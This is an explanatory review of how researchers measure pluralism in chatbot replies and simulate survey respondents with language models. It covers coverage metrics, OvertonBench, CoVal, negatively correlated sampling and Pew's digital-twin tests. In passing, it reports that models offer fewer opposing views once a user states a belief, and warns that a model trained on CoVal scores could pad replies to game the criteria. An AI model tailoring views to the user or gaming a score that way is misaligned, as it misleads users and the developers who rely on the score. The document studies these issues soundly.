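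Leaving out how many people hold each view can also create false balance. If a chatbot gives one paragraph to a view held by 2% of people and another to a view held by 90%, readers may conclude that opinion is evenly divided. Someone who reads one argument for and one against a well-established scientific finding may think that experts are split. Adding the percentages would correct the first impression but not the second, because how well established a factual claim is depends on evidence.

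A model that has learned to look for reasons on both sides may invent reasons where there are none. Sorensen and colleagues tested Kaleido on ten clearly bad actions, such as genocide, and ten clearly good ones. It produced no reason in favor of any bad action and none against any good one. They call this limited evidence, and Kaleido does make mistakes in less extreme cases. For example, it listed compassion as a consideration in favor of high-fiving someone because their dog died.

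VAL-Bench has a related weakness, since it gives every issue exactly two opposing prompts, regardless of how many people hold each position. "Evading accountability" is among the ten values its prompts most often suggest, although few people would openly defend it.

### Coverage and validity

The formulas for Wu and Bodhwani's two scores for Overton pluralism are

Coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

Validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

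H is the set of views that people support, M is the set that the model presents, and the vertical bars mean the number of views in a set. A model can raise its coverage by listing more views, but its validity falls if no one supports the added views.

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked Americans whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad gun rights, and found six distinct viewpoints. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, about 5% combined support for some regulation with support for gun rights, and the rest held one of the other four views. Weighted coverage counts each view in proportion to the share of people who hold it.

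| Views in the reply | Coverage | Weighted coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter laws and the mixed view | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0.66 | 1 |
| The other four | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.34 | 1 |
| All six, plus two that nobody holds | 1 | 1 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

The second reply has twice the coverage of the first, even though it leaves out the majority's view. Unweighted coverage is closer to the definition of Overton pluralism, which ignores shares, but it penalizes omitting a very rare view as much as omitting the most common one. Reporting both versions seems best, though weighted coverage requires population shares and so can't be calculated from a catalogue alone.

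None of these scores measures how well a reply explains a view, and all of them can favor long replies. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* uses coverage to judge statements meant to bridge political factions, and warns that longer texts could inflate the coverage score.

### OvertonBench

OvertonBench, a benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, uses 60 questions, 45 of them from PRISM. Its 1,208 participants matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each answered three questions in their own words, voted on other participants' answers, and read replies from eight models. They rated each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their own perspective.

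The researchers sorted participants into opinion groups by their votes, using the same method as Polis. A reply counts as covering a group's view if the group's members give it an average rating of at least 4, which means "mostly represented". The people who hold a view therefore decide whether the model has presented it properly.

| Replies | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
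| Best reply for each group, from any model | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Hypothetical reply that satisfies one group per question | 0.17 | – |
| Hypothetical reply that satisfies only the largest group | – | 0.52 |

The models, from 2024 and 2025, scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on unweighted coverage. Only DeepSeek V3 had a higher weighted score than a reply that satisfied just the largest group on every question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more within large groups, which makes it harder for the average to reach 4. Balanced replies may also lower the ratings, because someone who reads one paragraph on their own view and five on others may feel only partly represented. If so, it may be impossible for any single reply to get a perfect score of 1.

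The groups are small. Each of the 1,208 people answered three of the 60 questions, so about 60 people answered each question and about three of them held the mixed view on gun control. The scores also depend on how the software divides people into groups. If it had merged the two groups that the first gun control reply covers, coverage would have fallen from 2/6 to 1/5 without any change in the reply or in anyone's opinion. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) avoids set categories by comparing models' texts with individual people's responses.

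Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers also tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict them. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the models' scores from human ratings and those from predictions. However, each test replaced the ratings of only one model and kept the human ratings of the other seven, which makes a high correlation easier to get. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26, mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first. The models' scores are close together, so small changes can reorder them, but a developer still could not safely use the predictions to choose between models.

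### PLURALEVAL

In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) build their reference set from about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal disputes. Their method, PLURALEVAL, splits the comments into single opinions, groups similar ones and summarizes each group. A language model then judges which of these opinions appear in a chatbot's replies.

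They found that models present fewer opposing views when the user reveals a belief. Models also become less accurate at identifying which opinions are popular. In one test, GPT-4.1 was asked which of two opinions about a personal dispute had received more votes. It was right 77% of the time with a neutral prompt and 71% of the time when the prompt included a user's belief. Overton pluralism can therefore be weakest in conversations where the user would learn the most from other views.

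The language model matches opinions imprecisely. Two people checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 80%. In most of the errors, the model was too lenient and counted opinions on the same topic as the same opinion. If half of the 100 verdicts were matches, up to 40% of those matches could be wrong, and real coverage could be well below the reported figures. Mundada and colleagues reply that the leniency applies to every model being compared, so the comparisons still hold.

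Peer reviewers also objected that nobody had tested whether people find higher-scoring replies more pluralistic, and that the main experiment counts views across several replies to the same prompt, while a user normally sees only one. OvertonBench avoids both problems, but PLURALEVAL can use any public discussion without recruiting participants.

### Who decides which views to list

In each method, the people or models that supply or select the material can leave views out. GPT-4 proposed every entry in ValuePrism. VAL-Bench depends on what Wikipedia's editors regard as a controversy and on a model's judgement of whether it matters. Reddit's users are disproportionately male. The Society Library's researchers chose which sources to read.

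The sample size also limits which views OvertonBench captures. It has no explicit rule against fringe views but will still miss most of them, because a view that 1% of Americans hold has a 55% chance of not appearing among 60 randomly chosen people.

The two tests of a reasonable view in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, suggestive evidence and substantial public support, can conflict. For example, a false belief about vaccines may be popular, and a well-argued position on animal rights may have few supporters. An older catalogue, *Seeing Things from a Different Angle* (2019), relied on annotators' judgement. It instructed them to set aside their own opinions and look for perspectives that might convince people with other worldviews, and let them mark an entry as "Not a Valid Perspective". Such judgements are least reliable for views the annotators have never encountered.

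Developers could make these choices easier to challenge by recording every view they find before filtering any out. They would include each view's source and, if known, the share of people who hold it, and then publish the rule that decides which views a chatbot presents. Someone who thinks the rule is too strict could then see which views it removes.

The answer also depends on the country, since a view on alcohol or blasphemy that is ordinary in one may be unthinkable in another. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and counted four as studies of Overton pluralism. None of the four compared the range of acceptable views between countries or social groups.

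## CoVal: rankings with reasons

A perspective catalogue lists considerations that may be relevant to a question, but it doesn't show which of them lead people to prefer one chatbot reply to another. OpenAI collected both preferences and reasons for the study described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people living in 19 countries read questions to which people might reasonably want different replies. For each question, they ranked four replies, explained their ranking and rated possible criteria for a good reply. Each person reviewed five to 20 questions. Participants had to be able to read English, though they could write in their native language, and about a third lived in the United States.

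### What OpenAI did with the rankings

OpenAI compared people's rankings with its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. It had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies by how well they followed the Spec, which the participants never reviewed. On average, people agreed with GPT-5 Thinking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

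The 80% figure is weaker evidence of support for the rules than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. It might have ranked the replies much as people did even without the rules. Having the same model rank them without the Spec would show how much the rules contributed.

OpenAI then looked for changes that would close the largest gaps. In one method, a model proposed new wording, and the researchers kept proposals that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported those changes. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as the importance of recognizing indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI did not ask the participants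 whether they agreed with the final proposals.

The proposals then went through internal review. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can suggest a change and that a group from many departments approves the final text. The participants therefore had an advisory role.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the study, describes one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it did not. The adopted change mostly clarifies an existing rule on political persuasion. The Spec already allowed persuasive political content in general, and the new wording allows political content for a broad audience regardless of which politician, party or campaign it is about. The October version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) includes this wording, with a speech in favor of a candidate as an example.

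Many participants also favored political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of large-scale individualized persuasion. One example in the October version is a 41-year-old father of two who is thinking of voting for a candidate and asks the chatbot to change his mind. The chatbot may give him general arguments for the other candidate, but not arguments tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could get such arguments by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. OpenAI's guidance for campaigns also prohibits messages for individuals or segments of the public, even if a human reviews them first.

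OpenAI had a good reason to overrule the participants here. The participants ranked four replies to a single user, one conversation at a time, so their rankings didn't capture the risk of tailored arguments used on a large scale. One such argument may do no harm to the person who asks for it, but a campaign that could send a different one to every voter would be much more worrying.

The other proposal was to allow erotica for consenting adults, which a large share of participants supported. OpenAI had already said it intended to do this, but it postponed the change to work on safeguards. In March 2026, the company put its plans for a sexually explicit chatbot on hold indefinitely, AFP reported in *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

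### From rankings to criteria

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the criteria that participants had rated and written in the same study. After ranking the four replies, each participant rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. A positive rating means that a reply should do what the criterion describes, and a negative rating means that it should avoid doing so. Ratings further from zero mean that the participant cares more. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. Nobody else saw these, so each has a rating only from its author.

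Language models removed entries that were unusable, such as "+1", or contradictory, such as a demand to both be neutral and take a side. The result, CoVal-full, contains 986 questions and about 15,000 criteria, an average of 15.4 per question. If everyone saw the same six ready-made criteria for a question, individual participants contributed about nine of the 15.

CoVal-full keeps criteria that conflict with one another. CoVal-core is a shorter version with up to four criteria per question. To produce it, Hitzig and colleagues used language models and human review to rephrase each criterion as something a reply should do, merge overlapping ones, and select the highest-rated ones that didn't conflict. For example, participants negatively rated replies hinting that poorer people are lazy, so the rephrased criterion was that a reply should not imply this.

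One user asked about the economic advantages of polygyny (the marriage of one man to several women) in rural Senegal. CoVal-full has 13 criteria for this question, and the table compares some of them with the four in CoVal-core.

| Subject | CoVal-full | CoVal-core |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Neither praise nor condemn the practice | Same |
| Evidence | Give verifiable economic advantages | Same, with citations |
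| Religion | Avoid religious commentary unless asked; include relevant Islamic context | Nothing |
| Women | Assess benefits and harms for women; point out patriarchal power and drawbacks | Mention the effect on gender equality |
| Style | Use simple analogies, such as a small enterprise | Same, without the example |

The reduction removes the disagreement about religion, just as the public constitution in the Collective Constitutional AI experiment hid disagreements. It also turns the criticism of patriarchal power into a neutral request to mention gender equality. The suggestion to use analogies survives, probably because few people would object to it. Requiring compatibility tends to favor uncontroversial criteria, even if people care more about the contested ones.

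CoVal-core also loses an exception for overwhelming evidence in its criteria for a question about whether universal basic income would help the US economy. In CoVal-full, taking a clear, one-sided stance has a negative average rating, while staying neutral unless there is overwhelming evidence either way has a positive one. CoVal-core asks only for thorough pros and cons.

Some criteria conflict even in CoVal-core. In one prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One criterion requires the reply to keep a neutral tone and avoid personal opinions, while another requires it to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would agree with the second criterion, but a reply probably can't meet it without expressing an opinion.

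### How criteria become a score

Hitzig and colleagues use the criteria to score replies. In CoVal-full, a reply's score is

Score = Σ (r_i × n_i^¼) / highest achievable total

The sum covers the criteria that the reply satisfies, r_i is the average rating of criterion i, and n_i is the number of people who rated it. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria with more raters, but each additional rater adds less than the one before. Suppose the question about basic income had only four criteria, with these invented ratings:

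| Criterion | Average rating | Raters | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present arguments on both sides | 7 | 16 | 7 × 2 = 14 |
| Take a one-sided stance | −2 | 16 | −2 × 2 = −4 |
| Cite real trials of basic income | 9 | 1 | 9 × 1 = 9 |
| Hint that poorer people are lazy | −8 | 1 | −8 × 1 = −8 |

The highest achievable total is 23 if it is the sum of the positive contributions. A balanced reply that cites trials scores 23/23, or 1, while a one-sided reply that cites them scores 5/23, or 0.22. A balanced reply that cites no trials and hints that poorer people are lazy scores 6/23, or 0.26. On many real questions, no reply could meet every positively rated criterion, because some of those criteria conflict, like the two about religion in the polygyny example.

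The fourth root gives individual participants a lot of influence, since a criterion with 16 raters counts only twice as much as one with a single rater. Suppose a question has six ready-made criteria, each with an average rating of 5 from 16 people, and nine written by participants, each rated 8 by its author. The participants' criteria contribute 72 of the 132 available points, or 55%. If weight were proportional to the number of raters, they would contribute only 13%. People presumably give high ratings to criteria they wrote themselves, and there is no record of whether anyone else agreed.

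Repeated criteria also affect the score. Four of the 13 criteria for the basic income question are about giving evidence or examples from places that have tried such policies, so a reply that does this can get credit four times. The same category-splitting problem arose when researchers sorted PRISM's written wishes. CoVal-core reduces it by merging similar criteria. Its scoring is also simpler because it doesn't weight criteria by how strongly people felt about them, so a reply that satisfies three of the four core criteria gets 0.75.

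Hitzig and colleagues scored five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The versions that reason at length before answering scored higher than the chat versions. An internal version of GPT-5 that more often complies with harmful requests scored lowest.

Unlike a plain preference, a CoVal score shows which criteria separate two responses. For the parent's question, the chat version of GPT-5 met two of the four criteria and the reasoning version met all four. Only the reasoning version encouraged the parent to express unconditional love and provided enough conversation starters and a short script. A developer who thinks a chatbot shouldn't promote unconditional love as a norm can remove that criterion and recalculate. The reasoning version would still rank higher, meeting all three remaining criteria while the chat version met two.

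However, the result depends on correctly judging which criteria a reply meets. The chat version received credit for affirming that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones, but its reply never makes that claim. It asks for kindness and respect and leaves a blank for the family's own belief.

### Predicting a person and predicting a crowd

To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people to rank new replies to 140 of the questions. Of these, 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 were new participants from 31 countries. For each question, people ranked three replies:

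- the reply that the original participants had ranked highest
- a version of it that a language model had rewritten in up to three steps, adding another criterion at each step
- a version that the model had rewritten the same number of times only to make it clearer and more helpful.

The researchers first broke each ranking into pairs and checked how often a person preferred the reply with the higher score. This happened just over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was similar for both versions of CoVal and for returning and new participants.

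They then compared the scores with the crowd's order, which they found by averaging the position people gave each reply. CoVal-full put 75% of pairs of replies in the same order as the crowd, and CoVal-core 76%. Three replies make three pairs, so the scores matched the crowd on about 2.3 pairs per question.

The two results are compatible, because a score gives everyone the same prediction and people disagree. Suppose that in every pair, 70% of people prefer one reply and 30% prefer the other. Even a perfect prediction of the majority's favorite would match individual choices only 70% of the time. If a score identifies the majority's favorite in 75% of pairs, its accuracy on individual choices is

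0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60

An accuracy of just over 60% may therefore be fairly close to the best any single ranking could achieve. Better predictions would require information about the individual.

Personal quirks and careless answers also matter less in a group because they partly cancel out. If 70% of a population prefer a reply, one randomly chosen person has a 70% chance of preferring it, but most of a random group of 25 will prefer it about 98% of the time.

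A developer therefore can't assume a score that works well for a crowd will suit a particular user. Wu and Bodhwani warn against this inference and its reverse, because predicting individual users well doesn't show that a system represents a whole population. The crowd's order in this test comes from a Borda count, so CoVal predicts the result of a vote, not the distribution of responses. A person was more likely to prefer the higher-scoring reply when the difference in scores was larger, but small differences predicted the preference little better than guessing.

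The choice of replies limits what the test can show, because one of the three was written to fit the criteria used in the score. That reply may also have been more detailed than the original, and people may have preferred it for that reason. Hitzig and colleagues warn that a model trained to maximize the score could learn to write long replies that address each criterion only superficially. Results for the two rewritten replies alone would be more informative, because both had gone through the same number of revisions.

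The scores did worse on the replies from the original study, matching the crowd's order on 61% of pairs with CoVal-full and 58% with CoVal-core. This is surprising because the participants wrote their criteria after seeing those replies, and the replies' scores were further apart. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two tests are hard to compare because they used different sets of replies. But the lower figures may be a better guide to how the method would perform on replies not written with the criteria in mind.

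They are also well below the 80% agreement that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 Thinking when it ranked replies by the Model Spec. The two studies may have measured agreement differently, but a model that reads whole replies and has already learned a lot about what people like may capture qualities that a sum of separate criteria leaves out.

### Answers that nobody could choose

All three replies in the validation test were versions of the reply that the original participants had ranked highest. If that reply was balanced, someone who wanted a one-sided answer could only rank versions of a reply they didn't want. Their ranking would show which version they disliked least, but not what they would have preferred. The original study reduced this problem by having a model write replies from different points of view.

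*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), by a team at Meta, studies this missing-answer problem in detail. It gives the example of a person who writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would want secular comfort. If all the replies on offer are secular, a religious person's choice shows only which secular reply they prefer.

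To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or writing help, and chose among four replies to each. The researchers had selected two of the replies to represent opposite values and a third to represent a balance between them. The fourth was a model's ordinary reply.

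Most of the requests concerned the two dimensions that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize individual autonomy. Each person received a score from 0 to 1 on each dimension, based on the replies they chose. Scores varied widely within every country, but the differences between countries were small.

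They then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had another model classify the answers. In English, almost all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41% of people had scores in the same region, which the researchers defined by the models' lowest score on each dimension. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models' scores shifted toward traditional and survival values in Hindi.

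Developers usually collect replies for people to compare by sampling a model several times independently. This works poorly for values the model rarely expresses. If a model gives a traditional reply 4% of the time, the chance that four replies include at least one is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%, which is also the average that Zhang and colleagues measured. At that rate, a developer would need 23 replies to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one, far too many for a person to compare. Making the model's choice of words more random did not reliably help, because differently worded replies can express the same values.

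The researchers' solution is *negatively correlated sampling*, in which including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask one model to write all four replies at once and tell it that the replies should represent diverse values. Although the instructions did not name any of these values, the share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented reply rose from 30% to 53%.

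Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the new replies make it easier to train a model on different preferences. They had a language model choose the replies to PRISM's questions that best fitted a given value, such as tradition. When they trained models on choices among PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 models, the trained models' replies fitted the value little better than before. When they used replies generated by one model with negatively correlated sampling instead, the trained models' replies fitted the value better than the untrained models' in about 70–90% of comparisons. PRISM has participants from many countries, but this experiment suggests that the replies they rated were too similar to reveal some of their differences.

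The experiment shows what a model could learn from someone who always chose by one value. Real people also care about length, accuracy and tone, so their choices would be a noisier signal.

The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include a written explanation of the choice. The median participant completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which should make it easier to learn individual tastes.

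At least ten people judged the same replies for 2,582 of the questions, so researchers can see how people divide over them. Ten answers are enough to show that a question is contested, but a percentage based on them has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points.

Negatively correlated sampling does not guarantee that everyone will find their view among the options. With this method, 40% of the sets still had no traditional reply and 47% had no survival-oriented one. A model also determines what counts as diverse, so a view that was rare in its training data may never appear. Someone with such a view could still explain in writing what was missing. In CoVal, they could add it as a criterion, but only they would rate it.

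## Pew's test of simulated survey respondents

The datasets described so far contain answers only to questions that people have already been asked. If no survey has asked whether a chatbot should report a user's crime, a developer who wants to know the public's view can pay for a new survey or predict the answers with simulated respondents. Companies already sell such predictions. Start-ups have raised millions of dollars to produce synthetic marketing surveys, according to Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026). In September 2026, the Pew Research Center published a comparison of simulated and real respondents and concluded that the simulations estimate public opinion poorly.

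### From a profile to a share of the public

The usual method starts with a set of profiles. A profile might state that someone is a 62-year-old white woman from Ohio who left school at 18 and usually votes Republican. A digital twin's profile may include a real person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. The researcher puts the profile in a prompt, adds a question that the profile doesn't answer, and records the model's reply. After repeating this for every profile, the researcher weights the replies like those of a human sample and adds them up. The predicted share for answer y is

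Share(y) = Σ w_i P_i(y) / Σ w_i

Here w_i is the weight of profile i, and P_i(y) is the probability that the model gives to answer y for that profile. Some researchers record only one answer per profile, which sets P_i to 1 for that answer and 0 for the others. This can change the estimated total. For example, suppose three profiles have weights of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6 of supporting a policy. The weighted average of these probabilities is 62% support, while counting only the most likely answers (yes, no, yes) gives 67%.

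Researchers can check simulated survey responses at three levels, and a simulation can do well at one level and badly at another. In an August 2025 test, the survey company Verasight generated 1,500 simulated responses and weighted them the same way as 1,500 real ones. It compared the share giving each answer in the whole population, then within groups such as African Americans and young people. Finally, it checked whether the model gave the same answer as each individual.

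In an early test in 2023, the political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 descriptions of thousands of people from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and had it predict how each one voted. According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026), the predictions matched people's reported votes 90% of the time. However, the descriptions included each person's party, and roughly nine in ten Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate, so predictions based on party alone would have been almost as accurate.

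Later researchers found that the method was also unstable. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee et al., 2024) showed that minor changes in wording altered the distribution of simulated answers, and that the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months. The simulated answers also varied far less than those of real people. Kennedy and colleagues found that reordering the facts in a profile can change the totals by ten percentage points or more, which a sample's margin of error does not account for.

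### What Pew found

Pew tested digital twins for *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026). The simulated surveys were inaccurate overall, and especially for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), reports that the twins also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

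Both errors could mislead a developer who relied on the twins for pluralistic alignment. The developer could leave a minority view out of a chatbot's replies because almost no simulated respondent held it. The developer could also overestimate how much two groups disagree and train a model to treat their members as opposites.

The weakness on Republicans and Black adults fits other evidence. Kennedy and colleagues found that accuracy drops for less common combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans. A model that uses race or party as a shortcut will do worst for people whose race and party rarely go together. A Pew Research Center Q&A also describes earlier tests in which AI stereotyped groups, did worse on Republicans' views and understated disagreement.

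Pew has a stake in the result, since it interviews only real people and believes that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public. Verasight sells surveys of real people and would lose business if customers switched to simulations. These interests don't show that the results are wrong, and survey organizations are well placed to run this test because they have fresh human answers to compare with. But the interests are a reason to look closely at research by people who are trying to make simulation work.

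### Why better guesses can give worse totals

A model can produce near-unanimous answers and exaggerated group differences even if it estimates the true shares correctly. For example, 100 people might have identical profiles, with 70 supporting a carbon tax and 30 opposing it. The profiles don't distinguish supporters from opponents, so the best guess for each person is "support". This guess is right for 70 people, but the predicted distribution is 100% to 0%, a total variation distance of 0.30 from the real one.

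Another method assigns "support" to 70 of the 100 people at random and "oppose" to the rest. It reproduces the distribution exactly, so the distance is zero, but it is right about fewer individuals. The expected accuracy is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Switching from random assignment to the best guess therefore raises individual accuracy from 58% to 70% and makes the predicted distribution much worse.

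Recording only each person's most likely answer also distorts differences between groups. If 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support the tax, the best guess is that every Democrat supports it and no Republican does, so a 30-point gap becomes a 100-point gap. If the figures are 70% and 60%, the best guess is that everyone supports it, so the gap disappears and the public looks unanimous. Stereotyped beliefs about the groups could produce similar errors, and recording only the most likely answer would make them larger.

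Recording probabilities avoids this problem. Verasight did so in its Senate test, where the simulated voters showed most group differences in the right direction but made them too small. Pew found the opposite. The two tests also used different questions, models and profiles, so the way they recorded answers may not explain the discrepancy, but it is worth checking before concluding that language models always stereotype groups or always blur them together.

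### Vaccine attitudes in three models

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, November 2026) measured accuracy separately for individuals and for the whole group, as the tests of CoVal did. Huang and Lee gave three models the age, sex, education, income, religion and party of each of 340 people from the 2022 General Social Survey, a major academic survey of Americans. The models predicted how much each person agreed that vaccines are safe, on a five-point scale, and how much confidence they had in federal oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety, on a three-point scale.

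Huang and Lee also fitted an ordinary statistical model to the same six facts. The table compares each set of predictions with people's real answers using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers have to move along the scale for the two to match.

| Predictor | Vaccines are safe | Confidence in federal oversight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
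| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Statistical model | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The statistical model had an advantage because Huang and Lee fitted it to nine tenths of the respondents' answers before it predicted the rest. The model can't predict responses to a question that nobody has answered. But the result means that a researcher who already has a few hundred real answers should probably try simple statistics before a language model.

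The language models also made very different mistakes from one another. In the survey, 70% of people agreed that vaccines are safe, 26% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 4% disagreed. All of GPT-5.4-mini's simulated respondents agreed, while 34% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's disagreed, about eight times the real share. All three models gave the neutral answer for at most 5% of respondents. Depending on the model, a researcher who used only one could have concluded that all Americans agreed that vaccines are safe or that a third disagreed.

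Every model made larger errors for Republicans than for Democrats. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was off by an average of 1.62 steps on the five-point scale for Republicans and 0.60 steps for Democrats. It seems to have greatly overestimated Republicans' hostility to vaccines.

Next, Huang and Lee changed the prompt by moving the person's party to the start or middle of the profile and replacing a casual description with a formal survey record. They measured agreement with individuals by weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large misses more than small ones. Agreement rose in 23 of 24 comparisons, but only seven increases remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the formal style raised agreement on federal oversight but moved the predicted distribution further from the real one. This did not happen with the other two models.

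This result is easy to overstate, because weighted kappa can rise without any improvement in the guesses. It equals

κ = 1 − MSE / (Var(predictions) + Var(answers) + (difference in means)²)

MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between predictions and answers. The denominator is the MSE expected if predictions and answers were unrelated. It grows as the predictions become more spread out, so kappa can rise even when the actual MSE has not fallen. For example, if the answers have a variance of 0.5, the predictions have the same mean and a variance of 0.3, and the MSE is 0.50, then kappa is 0.38. If the variance of the predictions rises to 0.5 and the MSE rises to 0.52, kappa rises to 0.48.

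Huang and Lee found that this had happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its kappa rose by 0.046, but its mean squared error rose slightly too, by 0.017. The experiment therefore shows that a developer who chose a prompt by its kappa could end up representing the public's views less accurately without predicting individuals' answers any better. It doesn't show that more accurate guesses about individuals made the distribution less accurate, as they do in the carbon tax example.

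### Does more detail about each person help?

Some researchers have built digital twins from far richer data than six facts. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. The resulting agents matched their subjects' answers to General Social Survey questions about 69% of the time. When the subjects answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the headline result of 85%. Agents that had only demographic details scored about 14 points lower on this measure, good evidence that the interviews contained useful information.

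*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) is much less encouraging. Its first version compared, across 19 studies, digital twins with the people they simulated on 164 outcomes, such as attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Each twin had the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, but the average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was only about 0.2.

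The two results conflict less than they seem to, partly because they use different measures. If 90% of people answer yes to a question, a model that always predicts yes is right 90% of the time, even though it doesn't distinguish one person from another. A correlation doesn't reflect this accuracy, because it measures only whether people with higher answers also have twins with higher answers. The questions also differed. Most General Social Survey questions are about familiar political and social topics, which can easily come up in a long interview about someone's life. A person's willingness to share a particular false headline is harder to infer from what they have said before.

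More information can even make the estimates worse. For its *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Verasight switched to GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning and expanded the profiles to include voter turnout and a question about the person's attitudes. These changes did not reliably improve accuracy, and one estimate of attitudes on immigration was off by 11.3 percentage points. A longer profile doesn't show which facts matter for which questions, and better twins will probably need that evidence.

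### Predicting answers to new questions

A prediction can be new because nobody has asked the question, because no survey has covered the group, or because opinion may have changed since the data were collected. Success at one kind of prediction is weak evidence of success at the others.

In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight reports testing a range of questions with the strongest version of the method it could build. The estimate of President Trump's approval rating was about two points off. On newer or less prominent questions, errors reached 12.8 points, and estimates for party groups were 10 to 14 points off. Approval ratings appear constantly in the news, so a model has plenty of text to learn from, but developers would most want to simulate answers to the questions with the least text about them.

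One alternative is to train the model on survey results directly. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with a small model and OpinionQA, the collection of Pew questions. About 54% of Americans call more federal spending on education a top priority, 34% call it important but not a top priority, 8% a lower priority, and 4% oppose it. Ordinary training would push a model toward the most popular answer. Jo instead minimized the cross-entropy

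−Σ P(y) log Q(y)

where P is the public's distribution and Q is the model's. This quantity is smallest when Q equals P, so the training rewards the model for giving each answer its real share. Jo used 70% of the questions for training and tested the model on questions it had not seen. The average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13.

Some of this improvement requires no knowledge of public opinion. Untrained models put too much probability on one answer, so Jo also tried spreading out the probabilities by the same factor on every question. This alone reduced the distance to 0.17, more than half of the total gain. The rest of the gain suggests that the model learned something about how opinions on one question relate to opinions on another. Results on new topics were good only when they were related to the training topics, as politics is to trust in institutions. Training on answers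 from the game show *Family Feud* also made the model worse at creative writing.

In 2025, Joseph Suh and colleagues made a larger attempt at the same thing with SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 survey questions and about 70,000 response distributions for particular groups. Training on it reduced the gap between models' predictions and people's answers by up to 46% compared with earlier methods, and the improvement extended to surveys and groups left out of the training data. This is the strongest evidence that language models can usefully extend existing surveys.

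*Demographic Pluralism* tries to work without any survey answers. For each question and country, a model selects relevant traits, such as religion or education, and the software lists every combination. A model then removes implausible combinations, writes several different perspectives for each remaining group, and predicts a distribution of answers from each perspective. The method averages these distributions within each group and then across groups.

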